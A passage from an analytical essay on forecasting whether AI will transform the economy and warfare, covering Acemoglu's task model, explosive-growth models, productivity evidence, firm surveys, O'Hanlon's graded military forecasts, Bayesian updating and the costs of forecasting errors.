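Acemoglu models the economy as a set of tasks, some of which AI makes cheaper. His model relies on Hulten's theorem (1978), under which a small fall in the cost of one task raises the economy's total factor productivity by that fall multiplied by the task's share of output. Total factor productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital.

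The gain is the share of work that AI could affect, times the share of that work worth automating, times the saving in labour costs, times labour's share of total costs. With Acemoglu's inputs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is a total gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. It is small mainly because the first two numbers together limit AI to 4.6 percent of work.

Other economists, including Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel in 2024, have put different inputs into nearly the same formula. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios for 2030. The comparison below draws on the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

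| Forecast | Work affected | Worth automating | Cost saving | Labour's share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
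| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

The last three rows do not multiply out exactly because Korinek and colleagues work with the logarithm of costs. They forecast larger gains in total output than in productivity, partly because firms also invest more. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), in the extreme scenario GDP in 2030 is 32 percent larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises to nearly 12 percent. In the modest scenario, GDP is 1.6 percent larger and unemployment barely changes.

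Acemoglu's inputs are now old. His 27 percent saving came from early studies of call-centre staff and writers. His 23 percent figure came from research on computer vision, where a firm often had to build a separate system for each use, while a general-purpose chatbot costs much less to set up.

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, reran the formula with newer evidence and estimated a gain of about 20 percent over the decade. He started from his own trial, in which AI made professionals 81 percent more productive, and assumed that better models would keep cutting the time per task by 8 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the productivity gain on affected tasks reaches 175 percent by the middle of the decade.

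The 20 percent is too high for two reasons. First, a worker who becomes 175 percent more productive finishes a task in 36 percent of the time, so the cost saving is 64 percent, which gives 7.2 percent in the formula. Second, Merali assumed that every affected task is worth automating. Using Acemoglu's assumption that 23 percent are worth automating lowers the result to 1.7 percent, and a more generous 50 percent gives 3.6 percent. If AI could affect 60 percent of work, as Aghion and Bunel assume, and half of that were worth automating, the gain would be about 11 percent.

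Better models can raise Acemoglu's estimate more than tenfold, but even an 11 percent gain adds only about one percentage point to annual growth. The formula cannot produce explosive growth. It describes people doing today's tasks more cheaply, which is an efficiency gain almost by definition, and it leaves out new products and faster research.

Acemoglu thinks new tasks are the more promising route. In June, according to Fortune (2026), he said that AI would help workers most by letting them do things they could not do before. As an example of something new creating demand, he gave podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an October 2026 interview in which he acknowledged that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected, but said that firms were still slow to use them in production.

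### How growth could explode

When an economy adds machines but has no way to build more workers, each extra machine is worth less because nobody is free to use it. If AI could do everything that workers do, a country could spend part of its output on more AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more of them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which would double an economy in under three years.

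Research would make growth accelerate. Suppose doubling the number of machines and AI workers doubles output when technology stays the same. If some of them do research, technology also improves. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25, which accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. Doubling everything therefore multiplies output by about 2.5. The larger economy can then double its machines and AI workers again in less time, so the growth rate keeps rising.

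Even if doubling the machines and AI workers raised output by only 65 percent, the gains from research would be enough to keep growth accelerating.

Growth could also pass 30 percent without any research if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI doing one person's work would need about $15,000 of computing a year, and that a society saving a fifth of its output could then reach explosive growth. That estimate depends on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much as they assume, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices, though the price of computing has been falling.

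Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive economic growth, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They doubt that regulation could hold for decades, because governments would have strong military and economic reasons to relax it. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out. Erdil and Besiroglu still put the odds of explosive growth this century at only about even.

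### The tasks that are left over

Acemoglu's model and explosive-growth models differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will leave to people. In Acemoglu's model, AI leaves more than 95 percent of work unchanged for the next ten years. In explosive-growth models, AI eventually does enough of the work that the tasks left to people no longer limit growth in the rest of the economy.

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for the cases in between. Suppose people must still do a share *f* of all tasks, AI does the others at almost no cost, and the people it replaces move to the tasks that are left. Output then rises by a factor of

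(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0 tasks cannot replace each other at all. Estimates for the American economy, which compare labour with machines, run from about 0.45 to 0.87.

| Share of tasks left to people | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 times | 1.1 times |
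| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The second row is already above Acemoglu's whole range, even though it assumes that half of all work still needs people. But the formula gives too high a figure, because AI work is not free and not everyone can retrain. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI only increased the resources going into each task tenfold, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

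Speed also matters. A hundredfold rise in output over 15 years requires growth of 36 percent a year, while the same rise over 50 years requires about 10 percent.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how fast the remaining tasks might disappear. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind the Anthropic scenarios, reaches a similar view to the different Jones whose model of research appeared among the six tests. He and Tonetti call the tasks that hold production back "weak links". They find that a firm gains almost nothing when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost about the same. The gains come later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity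 growth up to 2023.

Jones and Tonetti's model automates research as well as production, as models of explosive growth do, but growth in it rises much more slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when AI takes over the last weak links. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

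*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model with bottlenecks, by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still become explosive if automation advances quickly enough. Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), represents the relationship between human and AI work with one constant number, though its developers acknowledge that the relationship is probably more complex and will change over time. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where machines do most of the thinking, so the estimates come from an economy unlike the one they are supposed to describe.

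### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain weak productivity statistics in a way that fits the history of electric motors. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), they argue that firms must redesign processes and reorganise work before a new general-purpose technology makes them more productive. Statisticians count the wages of the people who do this work, but mostly do not count the redesigned processes as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and overshoots later, forming a J-shaped curve.

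Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns 10 of them for two years to reorganise its work around AI.

| Period | Workers producing | Output per producing worker | Measured output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Year 1 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 | 100 |
| Year 2 | 90 | 1.05 | 94.5 | 104.5 |
| Year 3 | 100 | 1.20 | 120 | 120 |

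In year 1 the firm appears to have become 10 percent less productive, although everyone is working as hard as before. Between years 2 and 3 its measured productivity rises by 27 percent. The true rise is only about 15 percent, because some of the new output is the return on earlier work that nobody counted at the time.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated in 2021 that American productivity in 2017 would have been 15.9 percent higher than the official figure if such investment in computer hardware and software had been counted. Kristina McElheran and colleagues studied AI directly in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) and found that manufacturers tended to become less productive soon after adopting it, but that early adopters later did better.

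Weak productivity figures are consistent with both a J-curve, in which productivity dips while firms reorganize around a new technology and rises later, and a technology that will never raise productivity. But a firm that has bought chatbot subscriptions without changing how it works is not on a J-curve.

### What AI does for a single task

The evidence is strongest for single tasks, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and gave each either no AI or one of thirteen models. The tasks took about 25 minutes without AI, and graders with over five years' experience marked the results. People with AI earned 81 percent more per minute before bonuses, which corresponds to finishing in a little over half the time. Their average grade was 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3 for people without AI.

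The gains were much smaller, and too small to distinguish from chance, on tasks with several steps in outside software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants used plain chatbots with few tools, so current agents would probably do better.

On analysis and writing tasks, the strongest models working alone averaged up to about 6 out of 7 for quality. People using those same models made the work worse, averaging about 4.3, which was no better than people using much weaker models. If the same happens in offices, firms will waste much of each new model's improvement for as long as people rewrite its output.

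When a company gave more than 5,000 customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, the agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour, and new staff improved most. But METR's 2025 trial with 16 experienced programmers found that AI made them 19 percent slower, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

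The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can replace a worker altogether. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Judges compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at launch. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

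The score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, on complete projects rather than short exercises. But freelance projects are unusually easy to hand over because the client has already written down what they want, and the index excludes work that involves talking to the client or managing a team. A score of 41 percent also means most projects still fail.

### What firms report

The best data on workers comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to payroll records. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They compared the pay and hours of chatbot users and non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. Users said they saved about 3 percent of their working time. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in earnings or hours in any occupation,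 and the first version of their paper ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) takes this as evidence that gains on tasks do not carry over one for one to the labour market. The study is limited because its surveys ended in 2024, before most firms had AI agents, and because Danish collective agreements make pay slow to change. Workers could also have become more productive without earning more or working less.

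Surveys of executives show a similar pattern. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero and colleagues, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies saw some effect of AI on operating profit, down from 39 percent in its 2025 survey.

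The McKinsey figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Competition may force firms to pass their savings on to customers, leaving profits unchanged, as in container shipping. A firm can also spend as much on AI as it saves. The question about productivity avoids the problem of competition, but few executives can measure a change of 1 or 2 percent, and their estimates are opinions.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* cites a 2024 study that used employees' skills to measure how much firms had invested in AI before chatbots became common. Firms that invested heavily grew faster, mainly by bringing out new products, and large firms gained most. New products are closer to transformation than lower costs are, but growth may also have led to the investment, since growing firms can afford to hire more AI specialists.

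### Productivity and jobs

American productivity growth has been good but not extraordinary. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Quarterly growth varies a lot, and growth over the whole year was 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019 it has averaged 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947.

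Productivity growth has clearly picked up since the 2010s, but only to its long-run average, and the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT's release. The first estimate of the latest annual figure, in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the current one. That revision is about four times the yearly gain Acemoglu predicted, so the gain he predicted would be indistinguishable from zero in national statistics.

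According to the same release, productivity in companies outside finance rose 5 percent over the year, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Both changes fit a larger effect, because one would expect them if companies were replacing workers with AI. But workers' share was falling long before AI, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year.

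Another possible sign comes from the labour market. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from hires that companies never made, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

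AI is unlikely to explain the whole gap between white-collar employment and its pre-pandemic trend, because of the timing. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not do most office work. Interest rates had risen sharply in the previous year, and many technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. Measuring the gap against a pre-pandemic trend also assumes that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at the same pace. AI is a more plausible explanation for the recent part of the gap. If it is responsible, hiring should have fallen most in the occupations where AI does best. Customer support should be one of them, but Acemoglu noted in August that employment there had hardly changed in recent years (Fortune, 2026).

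### Why the gains shrink

A large gain on one task can amount to a tiny gain for an economy, even when both are measured correctly. The example below starts from Merali's trial, where AI cut the time for a task by about 45 percent. The other numbers are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One task | AI cuts the time by 45% | 45% |
| One worker | Uses AI for a tenth of working hours | 4.5% |
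| The same worker's output | Turns half the time saved into useful work | 2.25% |
| The firm | 40% of staff use AI this way | 0.9% |
| The economy | Such firms employ 40% of workers | 0.36% |

If AI cut the time the task takes to zero, the final figure would rise to only 0.8 percent. But if workers used today's AI for half their hours, put all the time saved to good use, and worked this way in 80 percent of jobs at 80 percent of firms, the gain would be about 14 percent. Better models help most when they change these four numbers.

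Acemoglu expects those numbers to stay low because the tasks that AI does easily come first, and the rest depend on context or have no clear measure of success. Brynjolfsson thinks they will rise once firms have reorganised, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict roughly the same in "AI as Normal Technology". Those who expect explosive growth think the calculation will stop applying, because an AI that completes a whole project does not need a worker to find time for it. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for their view. The McKinsey figure has not risen, which is better evidence for the other two views.

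In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that AI may eventually do nearly everything, but expects the large gains to come late because firms must first automate the vast majority of weak links. A small early gain is therefore compatible with almost any eventual outcome, as in the three logistic curves earlier.

### Are firms with old methods failing?

Across the whole economy, AI looks like an efficiency gain so far.

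| Test | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Results | No break from the long-run trend in productivity |
| Use | Gains vary widely, and people often waste what better models offer |
| Adaptation | Competitors copy each other, so flat profits prove little |
| Old methods | Firms without AI still compete in nearly every sector |
| Reorganisation | Widespread use of AI, with little measured change in work |
| Bottleneck | Relaxed for writing, analysis and coding, but not for most other work |

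The old-methods test has one fairly clear exception, Chegg, an American company that sold students answers to homework questions by subscription. In May 2023 its chief executive said that ChatGPT was hurting its growth in new customers, and in October 2025 the company announced that it would cut 45 percent of its staff, blaming AI and a loss of visitors from Google. Chegg had announced its own AI tutor, built with OpenAI, in 2023, but its customers no longer needed a company between them and the AI.

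Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has also suffered. The number of new questions was already declining before late 2022 and has fallen by more than three quarters since. The company now earns money by licensing its archive to AI developers. Both businesses supplied written answers, which a chatbot can produce in full, and their customers could switch in a minute without ending a contract or retraining staff. AI can produce only a small part of what a hospital or a construction firm sells.

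Software is the sector to watch, because even Acemoglu treats coding as the exception to slow adoption, and new companies can now build products with far fewer programmers. A software firm whose staff still wrote every line by hand would have higher costs than its rivals. But it could survive for years, because its customers have built their work around its products and switching would disrupt that work.

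## How the tests change a forecast

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, is one of the few forecasters who have gone back to check their own predictions. In 2000 he published a book predicting how far 29 military technologies would advance by 2020, partly to challenge the popular idea that a military revolution was imminent. He graded the predictions in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018).

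### Grading a twenty-year forecast

O'Hanlon sorted the technologies into three categories. "Moderate" meant an improvement of up to a couple of tens of percent, and "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent. "Revolutionary" meant that armed forces could do important things they could not attempt before.

| Forecast in 2000 | Technologies | His grades in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 (computer hardware and software) | Both revolutionary |
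| High | 8, including robotics, chemical sensors and nonlethal weapons | Robotics revolutionary, the other 7 moderate |
| Moderate | 19, including ships, armour, fuels and jet engines | 17 moderate, radar and missiles high |

When transformations are rare, the share of correct forecasts is a poor measure of a forecaster. O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, though by his own grades only 19 of his 29 forecasts were right. Someone who had predicted moderate change for every technology would have got 24 right but missed all three revolutionary ones, two of which O'Hanlon predicted.

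His grades are also subjective. He reports that the number of pixels in infrared detectors grew up to a hundredfold over the period, yet he left their grade at "moderate". And he graded progress in the technologies rather than change in how armies fight.

His forecasts were most accurate where physics or slow procurement limited change. Radar and light barely penetrate seawater, which undercut claims that new sensors would make the oceans transparent. Major weapons take about 20 years to develop, so laboratories were already working on many of the weapons of 2020 when he wrote. He was too optimistic about devices such as nonlethal weapons, which looked promising in the laboratory but which armed forces hardly fielded.

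Robotics advanced faster than he expected because computers and other parts became smaller and cheaper together, and because the wars after 2001 gave the American military urgent reasons to arm drones. He could not easily see this by studying one technology at a time. He also underestimated how vulnerable computers would make armed forces to hacking. He thinks this may be the most consequential change of the period, but it was not one of his 29 categories. Both misses depended on what organisations and opponents would do with the technology, and the reorganisation and adaptation tests are meant to catch this.

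O'Hanlon (2022) expects military technology to change faster from 2020 to 2040, as trends in robotics and cyber conflict extend into AI. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026), a commentary on a podcast about Ukraine and Iran, discusses a "close fight revolution" but also the limits of using drones in place of manoeuvre.

### Neither list gives a base rate

A base rate is how often claims of a certain kind turn out to be right. Krepinevich listed ten revolutions and Biddle listed six false alarms. Combining the lists suggests that 10 claims in 16 come true, or 63 percent, but that number reflects only how many cases each writer chose to include. Ten more false alarms would lower it to 38 percent. Longer lists have gaps too. Ding and Dafoe cite a review of 73 books and articles that covers 60 cases of military innovation but does not mention electricity.

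To make a fair list, a researcher would collect claims before looking at their outcomes. The list might include every technology that leading defence journals called revolutionary between 1950 and 2000, with what each author predicted and by when. Graders would then apply the same tests to each claim 20 years after publication, with a middle grade for partial successes. The list would include failures such as the nuclear-powered aircraft, and a second list would cover transformations that nobody had predicted. Graders would still know the outcomes, but they could not choose cases to suit them.

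O'Hanlon's 29 technologies come closest to a fair list here, because he chose them in advance. Three of them, or about 10 percent, became revolutionary. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 2 to 27 percent. This rate is also for important military technologies in general, and it could be quite different for technologies that people have called revolutionary.

### Working through an update

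Suppose an observer starts with a 10 percent chance that a technology will transform its field, then finds that organisations have given up older units or buildings to use it and that it eases the field's main bottleneck. In this invented example, the first finding is three times as likely if the technology is transforming the field as if it isn't, and the second is twice as likely.

Out of 100 such technologies, 10 will transform their fields. Suppose the first finding turns up for 60 percent of the transformations and 20 percent of the rest, and the second turns up for 80 percent of the transformations and 40 percent of the rest. If the findings are independent within each group, both turn up for 4.8 of the 10 transformations (10 × 0.6 × 0.8) and 7.2 of the other 90 technologies (90 × 0.2 × 0.4). A technology with both findings then has a 4.8 in 12, or 40 percent, chance of transforming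 its field.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 3 and by 2 gives odds of 6 to 9, which is a 40 percent chance.

Treating the two findings as independent is a strong assumption. An army that disbands its tank regiments will usually close the tank crews' training course too, so the closure adds almost no information once the disbanding is known. If the second finding adds nothing, the odds are 3 to 9 and the probability of transformation falls to 25 percent. If it is still 1.3 times as likely under transformation once the first is known, the probability is about 30 percent. The six tests also overlap, since organisations that cannot compete drag down the results of their field. Multiplying six separate ratios would therefore give far too much confidence.

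The starting chance matters as much as the findings. If the two findings are independent, they raise a starting chance of 2 percent to 11 percent and one of 27 percent to 69 percent.

A failed test also lowers the forecast, by an amount that depends on when the test is run. Suppose 90 percent of transformations would still show flat results after four years, as would nearly all other technologies. Flat results at four years would then lower a 40 percent forecast of transformation only to 37.5 percent. If only 20 percent of transformations would still show flat results after twenty years, flat results then would lower the forecast from 40 percent to about 12 percent.

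### Six questions with dates

A test is more useful in a forecast if it has a threshold, a deadline and a source of data that both sides accept. The questions below need two new sources. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and American statistical agencies publish figures on how widely productivity varies between factories in the same industry.

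| Field and test | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Warfare: adaptation | Will either army in Ukraine take 2,000 square kilometres within 30 days before the end of 2028? | The Institute for the Study of War's maps |
| Warfare: reorganisation | Will the US Air Force's budget request for 2030 include more money to buy uncrewed combat aircraft than crewed fighters? | Pentagon budget documents, due in 2029 |
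| Science: bottleneck | Will at least 55 percent of the AI-discovered drugs that finish phase 2 trials from 2027 to 2030 succeed? | The US register of clinical trials and company announcements |
| Science: old methods | Will people working without AI solve fewer than one in ten of the Erdős problems solved in 2028? | Bloom's catalogue |
| Economy: results | Will American output per hour grow by more than 3.5 percent a year, on average, from 2027 to 2029? | Bureau of Labor Statistics, early 2030 |
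| Economy: use | Will the productivity gap between strong and weak factories narrow in most industries between 2024 and 2029? | The agencies' figures on productivity differences |

The thresholds are judgement calls. For example, 2,000 square kilometres is about a third of what Ukraine retook around Kharkiv in 2022. A yes to that question would be evidence against the claim that drones have ended large advances. The question no longer applies if the war ends first. On the last question, a narrowing gap would count against the slow view.

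Forecasters should also write down in advance how much each answer would change their forecast. Someone might put the chance of a yes on the Air Force question at 30 percent if AI is transforming air warfare and 3 percent if it is not. A yes would then raise a 10 percent chance of transformation to 53 percent, while a no would lower it only to about 7 percent.

### What the panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale of past technologies. In spring 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that AI would match a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24 percent that it would match agriculture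 and 11 percent that it would match the rise of humans. The top two levels together correspond roughly to Karnofsky's transformative AI, so the experts put its chance by 2040 at about 35 percent. Their average rating had risen slightly in nine months, and the superforecasters' had risen about twice as much.

That forecast is about effects, but the panel also forecast a capability, artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave it an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The question was whether most panellists would agree that it had arrived, so this is partly a forecast of opinion. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected an earlier report after readers found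 an error involving a similarly framed question.

Karger and colleagues most clearly separated forecasts of AI progress from forecasts of its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI specialists and superforecasters how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, and how the American economy would perform in each case. Economists gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

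| Growth of the American economy, 2045 to 2049 | Overall forecast | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% a year | 3.5% a year |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% a year | 4.0% a year |
| AI specialists | 3.0% a year | 5.3% a year |

Beliefs about the effects of rapid AI progress can change a growth forecast substantially. The economists' figures imply growth of about 2.3 percent if progress is not rapid. Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 28 percent would raise their overall forecast only from 2.5 to about 2.7 percent. Keeping the chance at 14 percent but assuming that rapid progress would bring explosive growth of 30 percent a year would raise the forecast to about 6.2 percent. These calculations are rough because the survey's figures are medians.

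In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly as capabilities improve and discharges slowly as people put them to use. He was thinking of self-driving cars, which need approval city by city.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Panels have tended to underestimate what AI systems would be able to do. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On 38 questions settled by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both had underestimated AI progress.

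According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the forecasts that 421 survey respondents made for 2025 were more accurate about AI's capabilities than about its effects. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Kind | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Capability | 40% | 40.7% |
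| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking | Capability | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Effect | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | Effect | 2% | 0.6% |

One of the two forecasts of AI's effects was too high and the other too low, so they don't support a rule that enthusiasts overrate AI's impact. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on effects to extrapolate from.

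Recent forecasts have gone out of date even faster. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks up to 3.4 hours long with 80 percent success. While the survey was still open, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

Mathematics has moved furthest. In August and September 2025, the institute asked its panel for *Wave 2* (2025) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. A year later, OpenAI solved one of them, Navier–Stokes. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams,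 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer from 17 forecasters to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. But the question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so it could stay open long after the mathematics is done.

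Forecasters therefore have good reason to expect capabilities somewhat earlier than the panels do. They have much less basis for adjusting forecasts of economic growth, because no long-range growth forecast has reached its target date.

### What each mistake costs

Preparing for a transformation that does not come can leave an organisation weaker than if it had done nothing. Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that military innovation is most likely to do harm when a state's commitments exceed its resources, because the state then dismantles old capabilities to pay for a new one before it has clear evidence that the new one works.

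Greenwood cites three cases from Kendrick Kuo's work: the US Air Force's concentration on nuclear bombing before Korea, the US Army's divisions for nuclear battle, and Britain's armoured doctrine before the Second World War. British armoured divisions reached North Africa with plenty of tanks but too few infantry and guns trained to fight beside them, and German anti-tank guns destroyed many of the tanks. Germany had also committed to the tank, but its panzer divisions avoided this fault. Britain was right that the tank mattered and still made this mistake, so a correct forecast is not enough to prevent it.

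In the 1990s, advocates of a military revolution wanted to pay for new weapons partly by cutting troops and overseas deployments. If they had succeeded, the United States would have had fewer soldiers for Afghanistan and Iraq, where infantry did much of the fighting.

Missing a real transformation does the most harm when there is no time to recover. In *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, Overy (2024) describes military history as a long game of "catch-up". Germany had four years to respond to HMS *Dreadnought*, while France had six weeks in 1940. The historian Michael Howard, quoted by Greenwood, said in 1973 that armed forces always have the wrong doctrine and that what matters is being able to correct it quickly.

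There is usually an option between reorganising fully and doing nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that missing a transformation costs 100 units and reorganising for one that never comes costs 20. A small experimental team costs 2 whether or not the transformation comes, and halves the loss from missing it. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance of transformation | Do nothing | Experiment | Reorganise fully |
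|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| 25% | 25 | 14.5 | 15 |
| 40% | 40 | 22 | 12 |

Full reorganisation becomes the cheapest choice once the estimate reaches about 26 percent. In the earlier example, treating two overlapping findings as independent raised the estimate from 25 to 40 percent, which would make a planner reorganise too early.

The same reasoning applies outside war, though the consequences of a mistake differ. A university that stopped training mathematicians because AI can prove theorems would need many years to rebuild its department if people still had to understand the proofs. If it kept its old course unchanged and was wrong, its graduates would have spent years practising work that AI does better. Trying a new course alongside the old one would do far less harm than either mistake.
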